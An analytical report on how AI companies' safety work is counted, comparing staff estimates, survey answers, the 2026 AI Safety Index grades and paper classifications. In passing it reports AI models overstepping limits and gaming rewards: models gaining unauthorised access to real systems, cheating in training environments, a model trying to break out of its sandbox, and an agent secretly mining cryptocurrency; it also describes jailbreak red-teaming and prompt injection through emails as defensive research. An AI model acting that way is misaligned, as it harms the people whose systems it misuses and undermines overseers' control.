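Olson does not list the job titles that qualified or explain how Glass.ai decided which people with generic titles worked on safety. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how many of the 373 do borderline safety work, recalculate the total without them or rank the four companies. The total may be too low, because Olson thinks the search probably missed some relevant staff, or too high, because the search's generous rule may have included others who do little safety work.

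Olson contrasts safety staff with the money going into more powerful systems, but her total of 11,000 covers all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so the 3.4% is not a ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers. The number of salespeople may also be growing quickly. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a company with 40 safety staff among 1,000 employees hires 250 salespeople, its safety share falls from 4% to 3.2%, even though its research hasn't changed.

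OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, but the company again declined to give a better figure.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which uses a stricter rule, estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical safety work, across all organisations. If Olson's 373 people all met the same standard, four companies would employ the equivalent of 62% of the world's technical safety researchers. Glass.ai more likely counted many people whom the stricter estimate leaves out.

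*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. It bases its estimate for each organisation on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and calls the result an intuitive guess. One reader was surprised by how few researchers the dataset attributed to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like a paper count, this method understates teams that publish little.

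### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The companies have had a chance to supply the missing numbers. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, the Institute put a question to any company with "one or more teams focused primarily on technical AI safety research". It asked for:

- each team's name, with a web address if there was one;
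- its mission and scope, distinguishing "immediate product safety" from "forward-looking/fundamental research";
- the approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff, counting each person once, under their primary team.

The Future of Life Institute's examples of product safety were RLHF, preventing jailbreaks, and safety classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests or answers. Its examples of fundamental research were model organisms of misalignment and mechanistic interpretability. Full answers would have nearly provided both a narrow and a broad count for every company. The Institute repeated the question in its Summer 2026 survey, again with little success.

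| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Seven subteams and projects, no staff number | Eight subteams and projects, no staff number |
| Anthropic | Several teams, no staff number | Several teams, no staff number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
| Z.ai | Three teams, 20 to 30 people | One team, "10+" people |
| xAI | No answer to this question | Did not return the survey |
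| Meta | Did not return the survey | Two teams, no staff number |
| DeepSeek | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Did not return the survey |

The Future of Life Institute told companies in 2025 that they could skip questions that were difficult or inconvenient to answer, so a blank is not evidence that a company has no safety team. There is other reason to doubt that xAI has one, because the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

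Z.ai was the only company to give a number, and its two answers are hard to compare. In 2025 it reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, so much of that work would be ordinary product development. In 2026 Z.ai reported "10+" people and listed only a "Safety Center". It may not have cut any safety staff, because it could have left out the post-training team, and "10+" could mean 20.

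Z.ai described the Safety Center's work entirely as immediate product safety. The company has at least ten safety employees if product safety counts, but none if only fundamental research does. No other company gave enough information for even this rough comparison. OpenAI's list consists mostly of research subjects such as interpretability and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's also includes its safeguards team, which protects products already on sale, but the company did not say how many people work on safeguards and how many on research.

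### Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers

Anthropic disclosed a much larger number in a different context. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company said it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. An unspecified number of researchers also left pretraining or reinforcement learning, two stages of building a model, to work on safeguards and security.

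The post came a month after Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The security effort began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* still presented the secondment of engineers as current, writing that the company "is seconding" them. Anthropic says it started the effort because its models had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its own use of AI agents had outgrown its defences.

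Neither Anthropic's post nor Olson's column gives the company's total headcount. The table below therefore uses two invented totals and assumes that none of the 150 engineers were among Olson's 119.

| | Olson's count | With the 150 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety staff | 119 | 269 |
| Share if Anthropic had 3,000 employees | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Share if Anthropic had 5,000 employees | 2.4% | 5.4% |
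| Share for all four developers | 3.4% | 4.8% |

Counting the engineers more than doubles Anthropic's safety staff, from 119 to 269. The lower figure could be smaller than the safety staff of either OpenAI or Google DeepMind, while the higher one exceeds the other three companies' combined 254. But that comparison would be unfair unless someone also looked for engineers doing similar work at the other companies, which have not published equivalent figures.

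The count also depends on when it is taken. An analyst with full access to Anthropic's records might have found 119 safety staff in March, 269 in May and about 119 again by August. The increase is smaller when averaged over the year. If each of the 150 engineers spent three months on the new work, they contributed about 38 person-years, which would raise 119 to about 157. Glass.ai's method would probably have missed these engineers, because few people update their LinkedIn profiles for a temporary assignment.

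The sorting rule also affects how many of the 150 engineers count as safety staff. Olson's rule covers security and might cover reliability, since it refers to trustworthy systems, but it is unclear whether it covers privacy. If the engineers were split evenly among the three areas, a rule that accepted only security would add 50 people and bring Anthropic's count to 169.

Even the security work mixes safety with ordinary business needs. One result Anthropic lists is a reduction in the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Any software company, though, has to keep customers' data private. An engineer who closes unnecessary accounts protects both the weights and the data. Delaney and colleagues would have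 excluded a paper on either kind of protection.

### Why employees are hard to sort

Many people work on safety only part of the time. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to count each person under one primary team, which avoids counting anyone twice but can leave out a lot of safety work. Suppose ten researchers on a capability team each spend 40% of their time on safety. Together they do the work of four full-time safety researchers, but the company would count none of them as safety staff.

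In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, for about a month. It asked the employees responsible for the environments to spend that time testing and repairing them. Some environments had let models cheat to earn rewards, and others contained broken tasks. For the rest of the year, most of these employees would presumably count as capability staff.

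Safety work can also be done within a product organisation. Anthropic's website lists *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), an article about its safeguards team, under "Product", but Anthropic named the same team when the Future of Life Institute asked about safety research. An analyst sorting employees by department could count the whole team as either product or safety staff.

Content moderators are also hard to classify. Someone who reviews flagged conversations may spend most of the day on spam and scams, which make a product unpleasant to use, but may also catch a user trying to build a weapon. A company that contracts out this work will appear to have fewer safety staff than one that employs its own moderators, even if both do the same amount of moderation.

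The case for counting information security staff is stronger under Anthropic's own definition. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides its priorities into security (which includes preventing the theft or sabotage of models), safeguards, alignment and policy, and says that many of its goals need people from many departments. This breadth supports the company's complaint that 119 is too low, but it also shows how freely a company can choose its own figure. Anthropic could truthfully report a small number for alignment researchers or a much larger one for everyone who contributes to the four priorities.

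Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes a communications job that OpenAI advertised on its Intelligence and Investigations team. Whoever is hired would help explain the company's safety efforts to the public. A count based on teams might include them among the safety staff, but a count based on tasks probably would not, since publicising a safeguard does not make it work better.

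Team names also mean different things at different companies. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's "Model Policy" research team and led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental health problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports her move to Anthropic. A search of team names for "safety" or "alignment" would find her at Anthropic but could have missed her at OpenAI, where "policy" might suggest government relations work.

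A reorganisation can change a count of safety staff even when nobody's work changes. In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised to use 20% of its computing power on safety research. Olson notes that the company dissolved the team within a year. Leike left in May 2024, publicly criticising OpenAI for putting new products ahead of safety. A count by team name would have dropped every member, including any who continued the same research elsewhere in the company, while a count by task would have dropped only those who left or moved to other work. Neither count would have shown whether OpenAI delivered the promised computing power.

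### What staff counts add to paper counts

Staff counts can include people who maintain filters, investigate failures or restrict what an agent can do, even if their work never leads to a paper. Strauss and colleagues found very little corporate research on agents, for example, but that does not mean companies employed few people to keep agents under control.

Anthropic's work on its training environments shows how much a paper count could miss. During the freeze in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them. This work was partly ordinary quality control, since training a model on broken tasks makes a worse product. But Anthropic also had reason to think the fixes reduced serious risks. Its researchers had deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulated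 tests, that model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other organisations' systems.

Anthropic published that experiment, so a paper count could include it, perhaps as a single item. The month that employees spent repairing environments would not add to that count. A staff count could include this work, but only with records of how the employees spent their time.

Headcount is also a poor guide to what a team achieves. Olson points out that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, and treats this as a sign of how little the company invests. But she also notes that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. A low headcount is therefore better evidence of low investment than of poor results.

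Even as evidence of investment, headcount is incomplete because it omits spending on computing, which can exceed spending on staff. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 are $2.9 billion for staff and $4.1 billion for research computing. Suppose safety staff received 4% of the staff budget, or $116 million. If they used 1% of the research computing, safety spending on staff and computing would total $157 million. If they used 10%, it would total $526 million, more than three times as much for the same headcount.

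Counts of safety researchers and papers miss some safety costs. Anthropic paused work on most new product features during its security effort, which may have reduced its sales. In February 2026 it also discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that it was cheating, so the company had to pay for that computing twice.

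## A scorecard that grades present harms and existential safety separately

Z.ai's answer of "10+" safety staff and the other companies' partial answers became part of the evidence for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, a scorecard the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the July edition, seven reviewers, six of them academics, used evidence gathered up to 3 June to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

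The Index grades conduct rather than investment, and none of its 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget. The closest it has to spending figures are under support for outside researchers, where the Institute lists OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to an alignment research fund and a Google DeepMind fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year.

Readers still use the grades to judge how seriously developers take safety. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) relied on the Index to call Anthropic the safest AI company in the world. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) used the low grades to question AI vendors' safety controls. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quoted Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, as saying that companies' growing participation in the survey "shows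 that they care".

The Future of Life Institute also treats published safety research, one of its indicators, as a sign of meaningful investment, which is reasonable because papers take staff time. It treats another indicator, a strong score on a set of trustworthiness tests called TrustLLM, as a sign that a company has invested in making its models harmless and helpful. This is less certain, because Ren and colleagues found that scores on some safety benchmarks closely track capability.

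### Where the Index counts reliability

The six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most product-reliability work falls under Current Harms, which is about results rather than promises or procedures. Five of its nine indicators test truthfulness, robustness or safeguards:

- HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark made up of five tests, including one of resistance to jailbreaks;
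- HELM AIR, also from Stanford, which uses 5,694 tests to check whether a model refuses requests that it should refuse;
- TrustLLM, which covers truthfulness (including hallucination), robustness, safety, fairness, privacy and ethics;
- six benchmarks chosen by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which include attacks on AI agents, calibration and lying under pressure;
- protection against fine-tuning, which is further training that can strip out a model's safeguards.

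The other four are watermarking, user privacy, major safety incidents and military use.

The table below gives the reviewers' evidence on the four measures closest to border work. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

| Developer | Truthfulness (TrustLLM) | Robustness (TrustLLM) | Jailbreak resistance (HELM Safety) | Attacks on agents (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 44.5 |
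| OpenAI | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 41.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 68.0 |
| Meta | No result | No result | No result | No result |
| Z.ai | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 75.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.99 | No result |
| xAI | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 90.9 |
| Mistral | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 90.9 |

The companies are in order of overall score, but their truthfulness scores hardly follow that order. Mistral is last overall but second on truthfulness, while Google DeepMind is third overall but has the lowest truthfulness score. Scores for resistance to attacks on agents follow the overall order much more closely. An analyst who cares about hallucination would therefore rank the companies very differently from one who cares about agent guardrails.

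Some of the benchmark evidence is doubtful. Google DeepMind's average of 0.87 on HELM Safety omits a score of zero on a test of social bias, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. A model that guessed would usually get some answers right, so the zero may come from a fault in the test run.

Truthfulness has little influence on the overall grade. If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator in the domain and every part of TrustLLM, truthfulness would make up one sixth of one ninth of one sixth of the overall score, or about 0.3%. Reviewers can choose other weights, but they had little enthusiasm for benchmarks, saying that passing them amounts to "basic functionality" and that companies with strong scores had still released products that did serious harm.

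Some borderline work remains in the Index even without the Current Harms domain. The Existential Safety domain includes an indicator on monitoring AI systems inside the company, where OpenAI gets credit for an agent guardrail that reviews its coding agents' actions and alerts staff to suspicious ones. The Future of Life Institute also names Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block jailbreaks, among the constructive attempts at existential safety.

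An incident at Alibaba Cloud shows how the same guardrail can belong in either domain. During training, one of the company's agents opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The company's firewall caught it. The Institute lists the incident under Current Harms, but researchers who study loss of control also worry about agents acquiring resources that nobody gave them.

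### Which research papers earn credit

The Existential Safety domain has four indicators: a company's strategy, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. The research indicator covers work that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse, including interpretability, unlearning, model organisms and tests for dangerous capabilities. It explicitly excludes capability research, model cards and papers on hallucination.

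A company that reduces hallucination can gain credit under Current Harms if its model scores better on TrustLLM, but it gets no research credit for a paper explaining how it did so. It is less clear whether robustness papers qualify, because the Future of Life Institute names robustness as one of the field's unsolved challenges but does not list it among the qualifying subjects.

The reviewers saw a count of each company's publications. The count started from a dataset by Stein-Perlman that ran to July 2025. The Institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added more companies.

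| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to May) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four companies have none. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI comes almost entirely from 2023, and the two have been nearly level since then, at 27 and 26.

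This count defines hallucination work narrowly, and a broader count could change which company ranks first. Google DeepMind would tie with Anthropic if it had published six more hallucination papers than Anthropic over the period, which is plausible given its much larger total output.

Matching its rivals' publication count might not improve a company's grade. Google DeepMind has 12 more publications than OpenAI but a lower grade for existential safety (D, compared with D+). The reviewers also had three other indicators to consider, and some doubted the research itself. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Even so, the Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest in this domain only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers.

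### From domain grades to an overall score

Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company a letter from A to F. They graded against absolute standards, so a C for Current Harms, for example, means occasional moderate failures, reasonable robustness and serious harms mostly under control. The Future of Life Institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on, adding 0.3 for a plus and subtracting 0.3 for a minus. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get the overall score.

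Every domain therefore counts for one sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate a domain's grade without the hallucination or robustness tests. They can recalculate the total without a whole domain, but the Institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, and these appear to be rounded down. For example, Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is listed as a C+ (2.3), though it is much closer to a B- (2.7).

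Anthropic's six domain scores must add up to 6 × 2.66, or 15.96. Its B- for Current Harms means a score of at least 2.7 and below 3.0. The other five domains therefore total between 12.96 and 13.26, an average of 2.59 to 2.65 each. The table below shows the same calculation for every company.

| Developer | Overall score and grade | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Score without Current Harms |
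|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ | 2.59 to 2.65 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ | 2.28 to 2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | 1.95 to 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | F | 1.38 to 1.44 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | C- | F | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | F | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | F | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | 0.36 to 0.42 |
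| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | 0.26 to 0.40 |

The text of the full report mistakenly gives OpenAI a C+ instead of the C on the report's scorecard. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* mistakenly swaps the places of Z.ai and DeepSeek.

#### Without Current Harms

The top four companies keep their places. Below them, xAI could rise from seventh to fifth, because Current Harms lowers its overall score while raising those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It would pass both if its unrounded Current Harms score was below 0.32. That seems likely, since the reviewers criticised its Grok model for mass-producing sexual images of children, but the exact score is not public. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are close enough to swap places, and Mistral could narrowly pass DeepSeek.

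#### With Current Harms alone

Anthropic stays first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie for second. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rise to joint fourth. Meta drops from fourth to joint sixth with DeepSeek, and xAI and Mistral share last place.

Meta moves the furthest among the larger developers, but its drop is not evidence that its models are unreliable, because the reviewers had no results for its model on any of the four sets of benchmarks. They instead cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a jury's finding that led to $375 million in penalties, and incidents with sexual companion chatbots.

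#### With Existential Safety alone

On existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI each get a D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six companies all fail. This domain is the closest to a narrow definition of safety, but its grades don't rank the six failing companies against one another.

### Two new indicators since Winter 2025

Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the previous edition used the same six domains. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 existing indicators and added two to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use.

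Five indicators in the Current Harms domain cover truthfulness, robustness and safeguards. The domain used to have seven indicators and now has nine, so with equal weights, the share of those five would have fallen from 71% to 56%. A company's grade for Current Harms could therefore change between the two editions even if its models performed the same. Anthropic, for instance, drew criticism for "questionable military engagements", which have little to do with whether its models hallucinate.

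### What the overall grade hides

Separate domains have an advantage over a single count of papers or staff because readers don't have to accept the Institute's view of what safety includes. A reader who thinks that only extreme risks matter can look at Existential Safety, and one who cares about present failures can look at Current Harms.

The overall grade fixes the weight of Current Harms at one sixth, or about 17%. Changing that weight would not affect first place, because Anthropic leads OpenAI both in Current Harms and in the average of the other domains. Lower down, Z.ai would overtake Meta once the weight reached somewhere between 38% and 49%, depending on the two companies' unrounded scores. A customer choosing a chatbot might reasonably give Current Harms that much weight, but someone worried mainly about human extinction would not.

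Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the businesses that use them can build in their own safety controls. This is partly right, since the fine-tuning indicator counts freely available weights as a weakness and no indicator measures the guardrails that customers add. But Z.ai also releases its best model's weights and came fifth. Openness also does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, and the Index counts open models as support for outside researchers.

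The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several limits of its own:

- It relies mainly on public information, so it can struggle to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little.
- It cannot verify what companies say about themselves.
- It cannot assess spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.
- Its focus on documented practices may undervalue a company's safety culture.
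- Letting reviewers choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

It also says that benchmarks probably understate current harms, because they miss problems such as psychosis linked to chatbots, and that readers should treat the results as a lower bound on those harms.

The scores also depend on who the reviewers are. Axios notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns, so the panel may grade existential safety more harshly than others would. Grading every company one full letter too low in that domain would lower each overall score by about 0.17 without changing the ranking. A panel that cared more about everyday failures could change the ranking by giving the benchmarks more weight within Current Harms.

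## Hallucination, robustness and agent guardrails: how each rule sorts them, and whether they should count

The Future of Life Institute gives companies no research credit for papers on hallucination, whereas Strauss and colleagues count research that makes models more reliable. Judging between these rules is easier with examples of the borderline work. Three papers from 2025 deal with hallucination, robustness and agent guardrails respectively.

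### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the way developers train and test models. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

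Part of the problem starts in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and his co-authors prove that a well-trained model will produce some false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof relies on the fact that producing true statements is harder than recognising them. They imagine using the model as a true-or-false test on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. The test accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors and |V| is the number of valid statements. They then show that:

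error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements the test gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's own statements are false. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training data, and it is normally small after pretraining. The ratio |V|/|E| is also small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

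If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no pattern to work it out from, so the test gets nearly half of the statements wrong and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

Developers try to correct this in later training, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the field to change how it scores its main benchmarks, which no company could bring about alone. They think this would do more good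 than adding further tests of hallucination.

### Blocking questions about weapons

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic developed against universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer nearly every forbidden question on a subject. The team were mainly worried about people without scientific training getting reliable help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

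The defence consists of two classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. To train them, the team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of examples of each kind, which the team translated and reworded to add variety. Including permitted subjects makes the classifiers less likely to block innocent questions.

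Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Nobody got more than six of the ten answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, but this version refused too many ordinary requests.

The team then built a more practical version, which blocked more than 95% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The new version raised refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, so neither version has been shown to combine low overhead with resistance to determined attackers.

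### Checking what an agent does

*AgentArmor* (2025) presents a guardrail against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* addresses the same problem.

The system treats the record of an agent's steps as if it were a computer program. It graphs how the steps connect, labels the data and tools involved, and follows those labels from step to step to look for rule violations. For example, if an agent prepared a bank transfer using details from a stranger's email, the email's "untrusted" label would carry over to the transfer, and the system could flag it.

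*AgentArmor* reports that its guardrail reduced the agent's usefulness by 1.12% on 629 security test cases in areas such as email and banking. A business can add the guardrail without paying to retrain its model.

### Where the rules put these papers

Most of these papers appeared too late for the older studies. Delaney and colleagues stopped collecting papers in July 2024, and Strauss's team stopped in March 2025, after *Constitutional Classifiers* appeared but before the other two. The 2026 tracker includes only papers accepted at three conferences. The table below ignores dates, venues and employers and shows only whether each paper's subject fits each rule. All nine entries are inferences from the published rules, not the studies' own decisions. An asterisk marks entries where the rule leaves real doubt.

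| Rule | Hallucination (Kalai and colleagues) | Robustness (Sharma and colleagues) | Agent guardrail (*AgentArmor*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 80 papers | Could go either way* | In, under robustness | Could go either way* |
| Study of 1,178 papers | Probably in, under testing or alignment* | In, under privacy and security | In, under agentic safety or security |
| 2026 tracker | Out, under truthfulness | In, under safeguards or robustness | Probably in, under safeguards* |

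*Constitutional Classifiers* clearly qualifies under the 2024 study's rule, because Delaney's team give stopping users from getting help with bioweapons as an example of what robustness can do. The hallucination paper is harder to classify. The team define honest AI as systems that accurately communicate their beliefs, which covers a model admitting that it doesn't know an answer. But a paper must also bear on large-scale risks, and getting someone's birthday wrong isn't a large-scale risk. The agent guardrail raises a similar doubt, because resisting cleverly written inputs counts as robustness, but an attack on one customer's bank account is a small-scale harm.

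The study of 1,178 papers defines safety research broadly, but a paper must first contain one of its 23 search terms. The abstract of the hallucination paper contains three of them: "evaluation", "mitigation" and "trust". The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers* mentions safeguards, attacks and a "robust" defence, none of which is on the list. It would pass only because it contains "evaluations", and only if the search matches plurals. A paper that clearly fits the definition could therefore have dropped out because of its wording. The hallucination paper would pass the search, but a language model would then have to classify it as safety research. In the published data, just over half of the papers that matched the study's accuracy terms ended up in the safety total.

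*How much of ML research is about AI safety* has the clearest rule on hallucination, which it lists as a neighbouring subject outside the safety class. The rule is less clear on prompt injection. A paper on prompt injection is not about truthfulness or fairness, so the choice is between safety and general capabilities, and safety seems the better fit.

All three rules count the jailbreak paper, and none clearly excludes the agent guardrail. Analysts who sort by subject therefore disagree mainly about hallucination. Robustness and guardrails become controversial when an analyst asks whether a company had commercial reasons to do the work.

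### The case for leaving such work out

Work that customers would have paid for anyway is weak evidence that a company cares about safety. This is close to the rule behind the 2020 database, which left out papers that someone would probably have written for near-term reasons. The reasoning applies well to *AgentArmor*, since few businesses would give an agent access to their bank account if any email could redirect it. They would probably accept an agent about 1% less useful in exchange for protection.

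It applies less well to *Constitutional Classifiers*. Ordinary customers gain almost nothing from a model that withholds advice on chemical weapons, and they put up with a few more refusals. Anthropic also has to pay for the extra computing or pass on the cost. Sharma and colleagues say they did the work to meet the company's commitments on preventing misuse, though Anthropic also had selfish reasons to do it, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity.

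Reducing hallucination looks like the best example of work that customers would fund, since Delaney and colleagues expect more dependable models to open up new markets. But if buyers choose models by their benchmark scores, and guessing raises those scores, a company could lose sales by training its model to admit uncertainty, even though customers would benefit. This risk depends on how much buyers rely on public benchmarks. A hospital that runs its own tests, for example, may notice invented answers.

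#### Does the work track general capability?

Critics also object that results in some border areas improve automatically as models become more capable, so counting this work lets a company present ordinary progress as safety. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their capability scores. The capability scores they list range from −7.56 for a small version of Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

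TruthfulQA's correlation with this score was 81.2%, close to its 83.1% correlation with the computing power used to train each model. The score captures about 71% of the variation in the 12 capability benchmarks it comes from. A typical one of them should therefore have a correlation of roughly 84% with the score, so TruthfulQA behaves much like those benchmarks.

The results for robustness depend on the kind of test. AdvGLUE, which adds typos, swapped words and other changes to standard language tasks, had a correlation of 65.5% with capability. The original tasks had a correlation of 61.7%, so the changes hardly affected what the tasks measured. Among image models, the correlation was 97.9% for a set of naturally confusing photographs but −41.8% for images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool the model. The correlations for jailbreaks were also negative. The objection is therefore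 strong against research on difficult inputs but weak against research on jailbreaks, such as *Constitutional Classifiers*.

How to classify hallucination research depends on whether it aims to improve a model's knowledge or to make the model flag the limits of that knowledge. Ren's team measured calibration in two ways. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy for chat models, but root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

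The difference arises because the Brier score combines calibration error with a quantity that depends on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a calibration error of zero, and so does a model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. But their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

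Kalai and colleagues want models to stop guessing, which doesn't necessarily make them more knowledgeable. On the usual benchmarks, a model that followed their advice would score lower than an otherwise identical model that guessed. Their approach should therefore pass a rule that counts only work that improves safety more than capability. Building a larger model that hallucinates less because it has memorised more facts should fail that rule. A rule that puts every hallucination paper in the same class would treat both kinds of work the same way.

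The correlations only describe what happened as developers built more capable models, so a method that reduces hallucination in one particular model could still be valuable. Ren and colleagues considered testing safety methods on a fixed model instead, but said researchers had often ignored such conventions. Newer models could also show different patterns, since their results are from 2024 and the models they list include Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B, which are far weaker than today's best.

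Even a strong correlation would not mean that hallucination will disappear as models improve. Kalai's team point out that it persisted in the latest models of 2025. Their result about facts that appear only once in the training data holds for any kind of language model, so better designs alone would not remove the problem.

### The case for counting it

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that safety research should not be defined mainly by the risk of human extinction. They think such a definition would exclude researchers who care about other dangers, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extreme risks against safety measures in general.

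The review covers mostly peer-reviewed research. It drew on a November 2023 search of two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and on references followed from 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 papers, of which 383 remained after reading. To be included, a paper had to give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation and offer something useful beyond one narrow application.

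The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data that cause models to fail. Others covered attacks on models, ways to monitor them, and how an AI system can explore its surroundings without doing damage. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare these subjects with older kinds of engineering, for example likening consistent model performance to reliability engineering, and keeping an agent within limits to the control of aircraft and other complex machines. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of this older work.

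The comparison with aviation supports a broad count. Aircraft manufacturers have to keep wings from breaking to sell planes, but that work still counts as aviation safety. On this view, commercial motives are a reason to expect more safety work, and they don't make the work less useful.

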